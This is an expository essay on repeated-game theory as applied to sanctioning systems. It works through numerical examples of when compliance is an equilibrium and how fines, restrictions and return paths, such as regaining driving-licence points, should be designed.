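# Sanctions with a way back: when compliance with a governance system is an equilibrium

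## What it means for compliance to be an equilibrium

A governance layer is the body or mechanism that monitors a group's members, sanctions them when they break its rules, and restores their standing afterwards. The members may be people, firms, states or software agents. A fishing cooperative that suspends a boat for overfishing and readmits it the next season has a governance layer, as does an online marketplace that hides a dishonest seller's listings for a month. One published system does the same for AI agents in a simulated market. A member under no sanction is in good standing, and the return path is the rule by which a sanctioned member regains good standing. Some return paths require only that time passes, while others require a payment or a period of demonstrated compliance.

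Members may comply out of habit or because they agree with the rules, but game theorists usually consider only self-interest. Compliance is an equilibrium when complying is each member's best choice for its own payoff, given what it expects the others to do, so it can continue without anyone's goodwill. This must hold both for members that have never violated the rules and for members under sanction, which must prefer to serve the sanction, return and comply from then on. A harsh penalty may deter first violations but leave a sanctioned member with no reason to return.

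### One period and many

The analysis starts from a stage game, a single round in which each player picks an action and receives a payoff. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in Slantchev's *Game Theory* (2004), two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns nothing. A player earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Both players would still earn more if both cooperated.

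In a repeated game, the same players play the same stage game every period and see what happened in earlier periods. A strategy is a rule that fixes an action after every possible history, so players can base how they treat someone on what that player did before. Under the bluntest such rule, "grim trigger", a player cooperates until somebody defects, then defects for ever. This sanction amounts to permanent exclusion, because the other players never cooperate again.

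The threat deters defection only if players value future payoffs enough. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a player puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. A payoff of c in every period is worth c + δc + δ²c + ..., or c/(1 − δ). Under grim trigger, steady cooperation in Slantchev's game is worth 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 3 now and 1 in every later period, which is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting whenever δ is 1/2 or more.

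Besides impatience, δ reflects the chance that the relationship will end before the next period, because a payoff that may never come is worth less today. A member that does not mind waiting but sees a 10 per cent chance, each period, that the relationship will end has δ = 0.9. If it also values a payoff one period away at 0.95 of the same payoff now, δ = 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

### A known last period and an uncertain one

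A known end to the interaction can destroy cooperation altogether, whereas an uncertain one only lowers δ. *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen 2005) illustrates this with the chainstore paradox, which it credits to Selten. A chain has outlets in 20 markets and faces a possible entrant in each, in turn. Fighting an entrant costs the chain more than sharing the market, but an early fight might deter later entrants. In the twentieth market there are no later entrants to deter, so the chain shares. Everyone can foresee this, so a fight in the nineteenth market would deter no one, and the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier market, so the chain never fights. An enforcer who loses by carrying out its threats faces the same problem. Similarly, in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, both players defect in the last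 round. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect then too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round.

The unravelling depends on the stage game having exactly one Nash equilibrium. *Notes for Repeated Games* (Modica, 2025) gives the general result that any finite repetition of such a game, if threats must be credible, consists of that equilibrium in every round. If the stage game has several equilibria, the players may be able to punish a departure by playing a worse one at the end. *Repeated Games*, a lecture handout from the London School of Economics, contains a small example. Mutual cooperation pays 5 each, and a player who departs from it gets 6. The stage game also has a good equilibrium that pays 4 each and a bad one that pays 1 each. The players meet exactly twice, and in the second meeting they play the good equilibrium if both cooperated in the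 first and the bad one otherwise. Complying brings 5 + 4δ and departing brings at most 6 + δ, so complying is at least as good once δ reaches 1/3, even though both players know which meeting is the last.

Doubt about the other side's motives has a similar effect. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved that a small chance that a player is "crazy", meaning disposed to punish no matter how much it hurts them, can sustain cooperation through most of a long but finite game. The result is limited, because they could support practically any outcome by varying the kind of craziness they assumed.

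Whether the backward argument applies depends on the kind of uncertainty members have about the end, and Rasmusen distinguishes two cases. If members know that the arrangement will end at some uncertain time before a fixed date, the longest possible future shrinks as that date approaches, and the argument applies. If the arrangement instead has a constant chance of ending each period, the future looks the same after a hundred periods as it did at the start. When that chance is 10 per cent, members always expect ten more periods, counting the present one. No period is known to be the last, and the risk of termination is included in δ.

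### Threats that somebody would carry out

Nash equilibrium is too weak a standard for judging a sanctioning system, because it allows threats that nobody would carry out. In an example from Modica, two players each get 6 per period if both behave. The first player can grab 7, leaving the second with 1. The second can retaliate in later periods with an action that holds the first player to 0 but gives the second −1 each time. If the second player threatens to retaliate for ever, a patient first player behaves, because grabbing would gain 1 once but lose 6 in every later period. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But if the first player did grab, the second would get −1 per period by retaliating and at least 1 by not retaliating, and so would have no reason to carry out the threat.

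A punishment strategy can also fail because the violator would not follow it. Slantchev describes a naive grim trigger, in which each player punishes the other's defections for ever but ignores its own. A player who has just defected is supposed to return to cooperating while the other punishes. Cooperating earns 0 in the next period and 1 afterwards, whereas defecting earns 1 straight away, so the violator will defect again. Slantchev's ordinary grim trigger fixes this by having both players defect after any defection, whoever committed it.

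A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes both kinds of failure. It is a set of strategies that nobody gains by deviating from after any history, including histories the strategies would never produce. For a governance layer, those are the histories that contain violations and sanctions. A designer who hopes sanctions will be rare still has to work out what everyone would want to do during one.

### Checking a system status by status

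In a system with clear rules, a member's current status is usually all that matters about the past, so we can check a few statuses instead of infinitely many histories. We list the statuses, write one equation for the value of each, solve the equations, and then check whether anyone, in any status, would gain by departing from the rules once and following them again afterwards. This last step is the one-shot deviation test.

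In this section's running example, a member earns 10 in each period in which it complies in good standing. A violation adds a gain, g, of 6, so the member earns 16 in that period. The governance layer detects every violation, though real ones make mistakes, which changes the calculations. It restricts the violator for the next two periods, during which the member earns 4 per period and cannot violate. The member then returns automatically to good standing. The discount factor is 0.9.

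A member has one of three statuses: good standing, restricted with two periods left, or restricted with one period left. The continuation value of a status is the discounted total payoff that a member with that status expects from this period on if everybody follows the rules. G, R2 and R1 denote the three values, in that order. Each equals this period's payoff plus 0.9 times the value of next period's status.

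| Status | Value equation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Good standing | G = 10 + 0.9 × G | 100 |
| One period of restriction left | R1 = 4 + 0.9 × G | 94 |
| Two periods of restriction left | R2 = 4 + 0.9 × R1 | 88.6 |

A member in good standing that complies has 100. If it violates once and follows the rules afterwards, it gets 16 now and starts the next period with two periods of restriction ahead, which gives 16 + 0.9 × 88.6 = 95.74. Complying is better by 4.26. Comparing the gain and loss directly gives the same difference. The member gains 6 at once from the violation, then loses 6 in each of the next two periods under restriction, and those losses are worth 5.4 and 4.86 today.

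In the example, a restricted member has no choice to make, so it cannot deviate. Once it is back in good standing, it is in the same position as a member that never violated, so the comparison of 100 with 95.74 applies to it too. Compliance is therefore the best choice both before and after a sanction. This conclusion depends on the list of statuses being complete. If the governance layer treated former violators differently, for instance by restricting them for longer after another violation, "good standing with a record" would be a separate status with its own equation.

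If the governance layer can choose whether to restrict violators, equilibrium requires that it too has nothing to gain by deviating. Here the restriction is automatic, so there is no choice to check. Where officials or fellow members impose it, they have payoffs of their own. If restricting someone takes effort and an official loses nothing by skipping it, the official will skip it, and the 95.74 figure won't apply because it assumes the sanction is imposed.

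Compliance can be hardest to sustain among members who are already under sanction. Modica adapts a game between two firms that earn 10 each by holding output low. A firm that cheats with medium output earns 15 for one period, and if both produce medium output they earn 7 each. If the punishment for cheating is medium output forever, cooperation requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.625. Under a temporary sanction, both firms respond to any departure by producing so much for one period that each loses 15, then return to low output. If either refuses to take part, the sanction starts again. Before any violation, this deters cheating at a δ of only 0.2. During the sanction, however, each firm must prefer losing 15 now to earning 0 now and facing the same sanction next period, which requires a δ of at least 0.6. Checking only members in good standing would therefore put the patience required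 at a third of its true level. Even so, the temporary sanction requires slightly less patience than the permanent one.

### Why a single departure is enough to check

The test considers one departure at a time, but in the running example, violating repeatedly is worse for a member than violating once. A member that violates whenever it is free to do so receives payoffs of 16, 4 and 4 in a repeating three-period cycle, worth about 84.3 in total, compared with 95.74 from a single violation.

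The LSE handout proves the general principle in two steps. Suppose first that some plan with finitely many departures beats the rules. If undoing the last departure removes the advantage, that departure was profitable by itself, and the test would have detected it. If the advantage survives, the departure before it is undone too, and so on until a profitable one is found. The second step extends the proof to plans with infinitely many departures. With discounting, payoffs far enough in the future are worth so little today that cutting the plan off at a distant date keeps at least half of its advantage, and the finite argument then applies. Without discounting, the principle can fail. In the handout's example, a person picks either a or b at each of infinitely many steps, and receives 1 if she picks a infinitely many times and 0 otherwise. Choosing b every time is a bad strategy, but no single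 switch to a improves it.

The gain from a single violation shows whether violating is better than complying, but it can understate how much a member gains by violating repeatedly. If the restriction in the running example lasts only one period, a single violation is worth 16 + 0.9 × 94 = 100.6, only 0.6 more than compliance. A member that violates at every opportunity ends up with about 103.2. In Slantchev's game, as in the running example, the gain from a violation equals the loss from one period of punishment. He finds that a one-period punishment never suffices there, however patient the players are. Two periods suffice when δ is at least about 0.62. As the punishment grows longer, the required δ falls towards the 0.5 of grim trigger.

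The same arithmetic shows when a known end date undermines compliance. Suppose the arrangement in the running example is certain to stop after period 20. The member violates in period 20 and gets 16. In period 19, complying is worth 10 + 0.9 × 16 = 24.4 and violating is worth 16 + 0.9 × 4 = 19.6, so the member complies. It also complies in every earlier period, because the automatic restriction would still lower its payoff in the final period. Suppose instead that the governance layer can choose whether to restrict, and that imposing a restriction leaves it worse off in that period. In period 20 it has no future conduct to influence, so it restricts nobody. A violation in period 19 then goes unpunished, so the member violates in that period too, and by the chain store reasoning it violates in every earlier period as well.

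### What the folk theorem establishes

The running example concerns one rule at one value of δ. The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone wrote it down, is much more general. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman 1971) gives an early version. If every player prefers an outcome to some Nash equilibrium of the stage game, and the players are patient enough, they can sustain that outcome in every period by threatening to revert to that equilibrium for good. Friedman considered only Nash equilibrium, but Fudenberg and Maskin point out that his strategies are also subgame-perfect.

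Fudenberg and Maskin extended the result to a wider range of outcomes and, for two players, replaced the permanent threat with a temporary one. Their benchmark is a player's minimax payoff, the lowest level to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. They showed that two sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of payoffs above this level. If either player departs from the arrangement, each holds the other down for a fixed number of periods, and then both return to it. Anyone who departs during the punishment restarts it. The proof relies on this return path because punishing also hurts the punisher, and the prospect of going back to the original arrangement makes that loss worth bearing.

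Threatening reluctant punishers with ever longer punishments can achieve the same result if players don't discount the future. With discounting it can fail, as it does in a game given by Fudenberg and Maskin. The punisher in that game loses more than the violator, so each threat needs a stronger one to enforce it. Each stronger threat requires more patience, until no δ below 1 is enough, because distant punishments carry too little weight.

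In groups of three or more, the others must also be able to punish one member without punishing themselves equally. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a game in which three players always receive identical payoffs. Each player's minimax payoff is 0, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them an average payoff below 1/4, because nobody will help bring about an outcome that hurts everyone equally. The general theorem holds when payoffs can vary enough from player to player, a property Fudenberg and Maskin call full dimensionality. The players can then reward those who carried out a punishment by treating them slightly better afterwards.

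Where members are patient and their conduct is visible, some system of sanctions can usually make compliance an equilibrium. But by the same theorem, nearly any other behaviour can be an equilibrium too. Playing a stage-game equilibrium in every period is always an equilibrium of the repeated game, so permanent mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies just as cooperation does. Rasmusen concludes that it is "meaningless" to claim that a particular behaviour arises in a perfect equilibrium of such a game. This problem does not arise in the running example, where the sanction is automatic and the member has a best choice, but it does once people have to impose the sanction. If officials expect everyone to violate the rules whatever officials do, they may see no point in sanctioning, and if members expect no sanctions, they violate the rules, so both expectations prove correct.

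An equilibrium can also be good for the members and bad for everybody else. Modica applies Friedman's theorem to firms that restrict output to keep prices high, a practice antitrust law exists to prevent. The firms' threats against one another work exactly like a governance layer's sanctions. By his formulas, two firms can sustain the arrangement when δ is at least 0.53, and ten firms need at least 0.75. The minimum approaches 1 as the number of firms grows, because the gain from cheating becomes very large relative to a firm's share of the collusive profit.

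A result that holds only when members are "patient enough" is a weak guarantee. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, notes that the folk theorem holds the stage game and the quality of monitoring fixed and lets the discount factor δ approach 1, which leaves open how the three together determine the prospects for cooperation. An actual governance layer has members with a particular δ, so it needs the status-by-status calculation at that δ for its own rules.

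Theory alone also can't settle which equilibrium people will play, so economists have run laboratory experiments. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared prisoner's dilemmas that continued at random with ones of fixed length. The chance of further rounds significantly reduced opportunism, by amounts close to what the theory predicts. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many such experiments and found cooperation more likely where it can be an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2007), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that as subjects gained experience, cooperation declined where it could not be an equilibrium but did not always increase where it could. Compliance should therefore erode as members learn if a governance layer fails the one-shot deviation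 test, and even if the layer passes, compliance still depends on members expecting each other to comply.

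## Setting the size and length of the sanction

The running example assumed a sanction of two periods of restriction, each lowering the member's payoff by 6, for a violation that gains the member 6. A designer has to choose the sanction's size and length. Economists first studied this problem for law enforcement, where an offender faces a single penalty and the analysis ends with that penalty.

### The penalty for a single offence

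In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker treats offending as an ordinary economic choice. A person offends if the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005), Polinsky and Shavell show that a risk-neutral person offends only when g > pf, where g is the gain from the offence, p the probability of detection and f the fine. With an even chance of detection, it therefore takes a fine of 12 to deter an offence that brings a gain of 6.

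Stopping every offence is not the goal in either work. In Polinsky and Shavell's basic case, with p fixed, the best fine equals the harm divided by p, so people who gain more than the harm they cause will offend and risk the fine. A governance layer meant to make everyone comply has to base the fine f on the gain g instead, and set f at g/p or higher.

A risk-neutral offender responds only to the expected fine pf, the probability of detection p times the fine f, so an authority can detect half as many offences, double the fine and deter just as well. Becker concluded that with such offenders the authority should push p towards zero and raise f to match, because detection costs money. In Polinsky and Shavell's version, the fine cannot exceed the offender's wealth.

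### Replacing the fine with lost periods

In a continuing relationship, the governance layer can sanction a member by withholding what the member would have earned in good standing, so it does not have to collect anything. Let L be the member's loss per period of restriction, which is 10 − 4 = 6 in the running example, and let T be the length of the sanction.

A member that violates once gains g immediately. With probability p the governance layer detects the violation, and the restriction starts in the next period. The first restricted period costs the member δL in today's terms, the second δ²L, and the last δ^T × L. With probability 1 − p nothing happens. Either way the member ends up complying in good standing, so everything after the restriction cancels out of the comparison. Compliance is at least as good as a single violation when

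g ≤ pL(δ + δ² + ... + δ^T).

Bonatti (2015), in *Game Theory for Strategic Advantage*, puts the same idea informally: cooperate if the reward minus the punishment exceeds the temptation. The right-hand side is the expected fine from the static rule, with a stream of lost earnings in place of f. For the running example, where g and L are both 6, the condition gives these thresholds:

| Sanction length T | Least δ if detection is certain | Least p if δ = 0.9 |
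|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No p is high enough |
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.585 |
| 3 | 0.544 | 0.410 |
| Permanent | 0.5 | 0.111 |

The δ column matches Slantchev's results for his prisoner's dilemma. The p column is needed when the governance layer misses some violations. If it detects half of them and δ is 0.9, a violator's expected loss from two periods of restriction is 5.13, which is less than the 6 it gains. Three periods raise the expected loss to 7.32, so three are enough.

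Repetition also limits the size of the sanction. At δ = 0.9 the sum δ + δ² + ... can never exceed 9, so a member in the running example loses at most 54 in present value, even if the restriction is permanent. If the governance layer catches fewer than one violation in nine, no length of restriction at this L will deter violations. The most a member can lose is the value of its good standing, whereas the limit in the static theory is the offender's wealth. A governance layer can therefore impose only a small sanction on members who gain little from belonging.

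Becker's exchange of detection for severity also works less well when severity means length. Three periods of restriction with p = 0.5 give a violator an expected loss of 7.32. Doubling the length and halving the detection probability lowers the expected loss to 6.33. Repeating the change, to twelve periods and p = 0.125, lowers it to 4.84, and the member violates, because the later periods are too far off to make up for the lower chance of detection. Polinsky and Shavell make the same point about prison: people discount the later years of a sentence, so an authority that lengthens sentences cannot reduce detection in proportion. Raising L avoids this problem, because doubling the loss per period exactly offsets halving the detection probability.

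The loss also varies from member to member. Becker observed that the same prison term costs more to someone who could earn more outside, and the same holds for a restriction. A member that earns only 7 in good standing and 4 under restriction has an L of 3. At δ = 0.9 and with certain detection, deterring this member from taking a gain of 6 requires three periods of restriction, compared with two for the member earning 10.

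*Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers* (Kranz, 2012) gives a starker case, a prisoner's dilemma with unequal payoffs. The first player gains 1 by cheating and loses 4 in every later period if cooperation ends for good, while the second gains 4 and loses 1. Under grim trigger, the first cooperates when δ is at least 0.2 and the second only when it is at least 0.8. Kranz's remedy is for the first player to pay the second 1.5/δ in every period after the first. This makes cooperation worth more to the second player and less to the first, and both thresholds become 0.5. Without such payments, a governance layer with one sanction for everybody must make it strong enough to deter the member who gains most from cheating and loses least when punished.

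### Temporary or permanent

For a given loss per period, a shorter sanction always requires more patience. A member with δ = 0.55 complies if the threatened restriction is permanent or lasts three periods, but violates if it lasts only two. Weakening the deterrent in this way has no benefit if the governance layer never sanctions a complying member, because when the threat works, nobody is sanctioned and the return path is never used. This holds even if the governance layer misses some violations, since missed violations add no sanctions.

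Under these assumptions, permanent exclusion is the better design, so the case for a return path has to rest on something the assumptions leave out. The most obvious candidate is false alarms, which put innocent members under sanction. A return path can also be justified when monitoring is perfect, because some sanctions work only if the people involved go through with them.

### A harsh phase that members will serve

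In the running example, a restricted member has no decision to make, but many sanctions need the violator's participation, as when a contractor has to redo faulty work at its own expense. Suppose that a member earns 10 by cooperating and 16 by cheating, as before, but that a violator must then spend one harsh period earning 0. If it refuses, it can earn at most 3 in that period, and the harsh period starts again. After serving the harsh period, it returns to full cooperation.

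A member in good standing that cheats gains 6 now and loses 10 in the next period, so it complies if 10δ is at least 6, or δ is at least 0.6. A member that refuses to serve the harsh period gains 3 now but delays its return by one period, which again loses it 10δ, so it serves if δ is at least 0.3. Both conditions hold when δ is at least 0.6. One harsh period can be enough here because the member loses 10 in it, whereas in the running example the member lost only 6 and one period was never enough.

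If the sanction offers no return, a violator that serves it earns 0 for ever, while one that refuses can earn 3 in any period and has nothing further to lose. It therefore refuses at every δ, however patient it is. When there is a return, the member accepts the harsh period only because it earns 10 per period afterwards, and refusing would delay that. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application: Implicit Cartels* explains price wars in the same way. After somebody cheats, firms in a cartel flood the market and sell at a loss, because any firm that held back would prolong the war and postpone the recovery.

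This also limits how long the harsh phase can be. With T harsh periods, refusing to serve the first gains 3 and loses 10δ^T, because the lost period of full cooperation is T periods away. There is less incentive to refuse the later harsh periods, since the return is closer, so only the first needs checking.

| Harsh periods | Least δ to deter cheating | Least δ to serve the phase | Least δ for both |
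|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.422 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| 3 | 0.389 | 0.669 | 0.669 |

A second harsh period helps, but a third makes things worse, because a member with δ = 0.6 would rather take the 3 than wait that long. When a member had to sit out its restriction, a longer restriction always deterred more.

A return path can also fail for the opposite reason, that the other side would rather forgive than punish. Under tit-for-tat, each player copies what the other did last time, so a violator can regain the other's cooperation by cooperating first. In *Notes for Economics 200c*, Ali (2011) asks readers to prove that tit-for-tat is not subgame-perfect at any discount factor δ in a prisoner's dilemma where joint effort pays 3 each, joint shirking pays 1 each, and shirking alone pays 4 while the other player gets −1. Once one player has shirked, tit-for-tat has the two take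 turns exploiting each other forever. The violator will accept −1 in the first round rather than shirk again only if δ is at least 2/3. The other player will retaliate rather than overlook the violation and return to 3 a round only if δ is at most 1/4, so no discount factor satisfies both conditions.

### Stick and carrot

A designer could make the single harsh period worse instead of adding a second one. Suppose the violator loses 3 in that period instead of earning 0, but still earns 3 if it refuses to serve the sanction. A member that cheats gains 6 and then earns −3 instead of 10 in the next period, a loss of 13. A violator that refuses also gains 6, because it earns 3 instead of −3, and it also loses 13 in the next period, because it serves the sanction then instead of earning 10. Neither cheating nor refusing is profitable once δ reaches 6/13, or about 0.46.

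This threshold is lower than any in the table above, and lower than the 0.5 for permanent restriction in the running example. It equals the threshold for a sanction that holds the member to 3 per period forever. If 3 is the least that a member can secure for itself, no sanction of any length can lower the threshold further. The return path then requires no extra patience from the member, provided that the governance layer can make the one harsh period bad enough.

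Abreu (1986), in *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames*, found this pattern in a study of identical firms competing in one market. He called it stick and carrot, and wrote that it "arises naturally from the structure of the problem". Two numbers describe the most severe credible punishment that treats all the firms alike: how much each firm produces in the harsh period and how much it produces afterwards. A pair of simultaneous equations determines both, according to the passages quoted in *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005). This punishment is more severe than returning permanently to the one-shot equilibrium. The carrot is the most profitable arrangement that the threat of this punishment can sustain, so finding the most severe punishment also shows how far the firms can cooperate.

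A proof in Debraj Ray's lecture notes *Repeated Games* (2006) shows why. Ray starts with the worst credible punishment, whatever its shape, and rearranges it so that all the suffering falls in the first period and the best available equilibrium follows. He makes the first period just bad enough to keep the total value the same. He assumes that the more harshly everyone else behaves, the less a player can get by departing, so anyone who would have served the original punishment has no reason to refuse the rearranged one. At the optimum, members are indifferent between serving the harsh period and departing from it, as they are at δ = 6/13 in the example.

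The proof also assumes that the harsh period can be made arbitrarily bad. If its severity is limited, the punishment phase has to last longer, but it need not deter less. In MIT OpenCourseWare's cartel model, a price war of several periods can support the same output as the best one-period war, because a firm is deterred by the value of the whole punishment at its start. A governance layer can likewise make a sanction milder but longer, as long as members would still be willing to start serving it.

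Severe punishments enforce bad rules just as effectively as good ones. In a game from Ray's notes, two players could get 4 each per period by always playing the one-shot equilibrium. But the threat of two periods at 0, restarted whenever either player refuses to take part, can keep them in an arrangement that gives them only 2 each. This works when δ is about 0.71.

### Aiming the sanction at the violator

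Abreu's punishment hurts everyone, including those who did nothing wrong. Ray uses the three-output game from the previous section to show how a group can gain by targeting the violator instead. In that game, permanent reversion to medium output required a δ of at least 0.625, and one harsh period for both firms required at least 0.6. If instead the violator earns −4 for one period and 3 in every later period, while the other firm earns 5 and then 15, the punishment works when δ is at least 4/7, or about 0.571.

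An even simpler scheme works for discount factors of at least 8/15, or about 0.533. The violator produces little forever while its rival produces a lot, so each period the violator earns 0 and the rival earns 7. The violator cannot earn more than 0 while its rival produces a lot. The rival could earn 15 for one period by cutting its own output to medium, but the two would swap roles and the rival would earn 0 from then on.

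The scheme that requires the least patience in this game therefore has no return path. It works without one because the punisher earns a steady income from punishing and the violator cannot profitably resist. A return path helps when a sanction hurts the people who carry it out, or when the violator could profitably refuse to serve it.

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved that players don't need a different punishment for every kind of deviation after every history. Any course of play that some subgame-perfect equilibrium can produce is also the outcome of a simple strategy profile. Such a profile consists of one path that everyone follows to begin with and one punishment path for each player, so a group of n players needs only n + 1 paths. Whenever a player deviates alone, whether from the initial path or from anybody's punishment, that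 player's own punishment starts from the beginning.

With discounting, each player has a worst subgame-perfect equilibrium, and Abreu calls the collection of these an optimal penal code. If some elaborate set of punishments keeps everybody on a given path, replacing each punishment with the deviator's worst equilibrium also keeps them there, because staying on the path is worth as much as before and leaving it is worth no more. The players would carry out the new punishments because these are themselves equilibria. To check whether a path can be sustained, it is therefore enough to test one-shot deviations from that path, with the deviator's worst equilibrium as the consequence of leaving it.

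For this reason Abreu says there is no need to "make the punishment fit the crime". One sanction per member is enough for violations of any size. It also deters members from shirking the sanction, because shirking restarts it. This works only if members discount the future, since a member that did not would lose nothing by waiting through a restart.

If some members violate anyway, perhaps because their gain is unusually large, a uniform sanction gives them no reason to choose a small violation over a large one. Polinsky and Shavell list this concern, which they call marginal deterrence, among the reasons for keeping some fines below the maximum. The concern doesn't arise in Abreu's theory, where nobody violates in equilibrium.

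### When the sanction has to fit the violation

Abreu's theorem also assumes that players move simultaneously in each period, so nobody can respond to a violation until the next period. Mailath, Nocke and White (2015), in *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, show that simple penal codes can fail when players move in sequence within a period. Many violations, such as bribes and unfair offers, succeed only if someone else accepts them. Refusing punishes the violator immediately, but it also leaves the person who refuses worse off at first, so they will refuse only if they expect a later reward. The size of the reward needed depends on what the violator offered.

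An earlier version, Mailath, Nocke and White (2004), in *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, contains a small example with two players and two periods. In the second period both players receive the same payoff, which can be anything from 1 to 5 depending on how they coordinate. In the first period, the arrangement calls for player one to take an action that costs it 1 and earns player two 10. If it does so, both get 5 in the second period, which leaves player one with 4 in total. Player one has two ways to depart:

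- It can take 2 outright. To deter this, the second-period payoff must then be no more than 2.
- It can try for 5, which it gets only if player two goes along. In that case even the lowest second-period payoff leaves it with 6, so player two has to resist, which holds player one to 0. Resisting costs player two 2, so she does it only if the second-period payoff is then at least 3, compared with 1 if she goes along.

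No single follow-up can be both at most 2 and at least 3. Different follow-ups can support the arrangement, while a uniform one cannot.

The 2015 paper applies the idea to business partners who meet repeatedly. In each round, both decide whether to invest. If both do, the first partner offers the second a payment out of the revenue, and if the second refuses, both lose their investment. In a single round, the second partner would accept almost anything, so neither invests. With an investment cost of 10 each, revenue of 30 and δ = 0.6, the formulas Mailath and colleagues derive imply that a simple penal code can secure the second partner a payment of at most 12 per round, while a tailored one can secure 15.

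Surprisingly, the tailored code ends the relationship after a small violation but fully restores it after a large one. If the first partner offers less than 15 but at least 7.5, the second accepts, and the two never invest together again. If the offer is below 7.5, the second partner refuses it and both lose their 10, but in the next round they go back to investing and a payment of 15.

The second partner would lose too much by refusing 14 for any future reward to make up for it, so only the threat of ending the relationship can deter a slightly low offer. That threat is too weak to stop the first partner from offering nothing, because keeping all the revenue once is worth more than the relationship. An immediate refusal is strong enough, but, as in the harsh phase, the punishment is worth carrying out for the second partner only if cooperation resumes afterwards.

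The same problem can arise from a conflict between the people who have to refuse. In another example from the same paper, a player can either cooperate, which gives two others a total of 20, or offer them a bribe of 10, split between them in some way. The bribe fails only if both turn it down. Under a simple code, the future rewards for refusing must be the same whatever the split, so the best it can offer is 10 each per period. If the whole bribe is offered to one of them, that reward outweighs it only if δ is at least 1/2. A code that gives more of the later 20 to whoever turned down more works if δ is at least 1/3.

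These complications disappear when members are patient enough, because even small differences in future treatment then outweigh a bribe. If members are impatient, a governance layer that relies on them to refuse each other's improper offers needs information about what each member turned down as well as who made the offer.

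## Designing a way back that the sanctioned member will take

The three return paths are time served, payment and demonstrated compliance. Each works under a different condition, because each gives the member a different reason to come back or stay away.

French driving licences combine all three, as Service-Public's *Recovery of driving license points* (2025) sets out. A full licence carries 12 points, and drivers lose some for each offence. They get all 12 back three years after a serious offence, or two years after a lesser one, but a new offence restarts the waiting period. A driver who pays the fine for a serious offence in January 2021 should be back to 12 points in January 2024, but a lesser offence settled in January 2022 moves that date to January 2025. Points lost for all but the gravest offences come back after ten years even if the driver keeps offending, unless the balance has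 reached zero. Drivers can also recover up to four points a year by taking a road safety course, which lasts two days, according to The Connexion.

### Time served

The running example uses time served. A restricted member there cannot violate and returns automatically, so the only condition needed is the one derived for it in the previous section.

This changes if the member can still violate while it waits. Suppose the return date is fixed and further violations have no consequences. The member then takes the extra 6 in every restricted period and earns 10, as much as a complying member in good standing, so the sanction deters nobody. Time served therefore suits sanctions that remove the opportunity to violate, such as the suspension of a fishing permit. Otherwise, each new violation needs its own penalty.

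Quebec's driving licences work in this second way. Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues (2009), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving*, describe a system in which the points for an offence lapse after two years, even if the driver offends again. A new offence adds its own points, and a driver who reaches 15 (12 before 1990) loses the licence. In their model, drivers take more care the more points they have, and less care as those points get closer to lapsing.

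The data from 1985 to 1992 support the first prediction, though only for drivers with many points. A driver with seven points who committed another two-point offence was afterwards 19 per cent less likely to offend. Riskier drivers collect more points, so the incentive's effect was probably larger than that. But the public insurer also sent drivers a warning when they passed seven points, which may explain some of the drop. Only 1.4 per cent of drivers were in this range. The data did not show the predicted relaxation as points aged. Offending fell with time, which Pinquet and colleagues attribute to differences between drivers, since those who go a long while without an offence tend to be safer.

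### Payment

Now suppose a restricted member can return by paying a fine, F. In the period after a detected violation, the member earns 4 instead of 10 and pays F. In the period after that, it is back in good standing. A violation gains g and has an expected cost of pδ(L + F), so members comply if

F ≥ g/(pδ) − L.

The violator must also be willing to pay. By paying, it gives up F now and earns L more in every period from the next one onwards, which is worth δL/(1 − δ) today. It therefore pays if

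F ≤ δL/(1 − δ).

A member that delays payment by one period saves (1 − δ)F and loses δL, which gives the same limit. A member that is willing to pay at all will therefore pay immediately.

In the running example with p = 0.5, the workable fines run from 7.3 to 54. If the fine is below 7.3, a member gains by violating. If it is above 54, the violator stays out rather than pay, so the fine amounts to permanent exclusion. A fine of 100 deters no better than one of 54, because a violator can always refuse to pay and lose only the value of its standing.

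The range contains at least one fine when g/(pδ) − L ≤ δL/(1 − δ), which rearranges to g ≤ pδL/(1 − δ). This is also the condition for permanent exclusion to deter violations, so whenever the threat of exclusion would work, some fine that the violator is willing to pay would work too. A detected violator that pays the largest fine in the range, 54, loses 0.9 × (6 + 54) = 54 in present value, the same as under permanent exclusion, but the group gets the member back after one period. At p = 1/9, the lowest detection probability at which exclusion deters, 54 is the only fine in the range.

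A fine also wastes less than a long restriction. With p = 0.5, a fine of about 10.3 deters as strongly as three periods of restriction. But the restriction destroys three periods of normal earnings, while the fine destroys one and transfers the rest of what the member loses to somebody who can use it.

The same fine has to work for every member. The member from the previous section that earns only 7 in good standing has L = 3, so its fine must be between 10.3 and 27. Any fine in that range also works for the first member, but a fine of 40 would bring the first member back and keep this one out for good. An impatient member may have no workable fine. With δ = 0.55 and L = 6, deterrence requires a fine of at least 15.8, but the member will pay at most 7.3.

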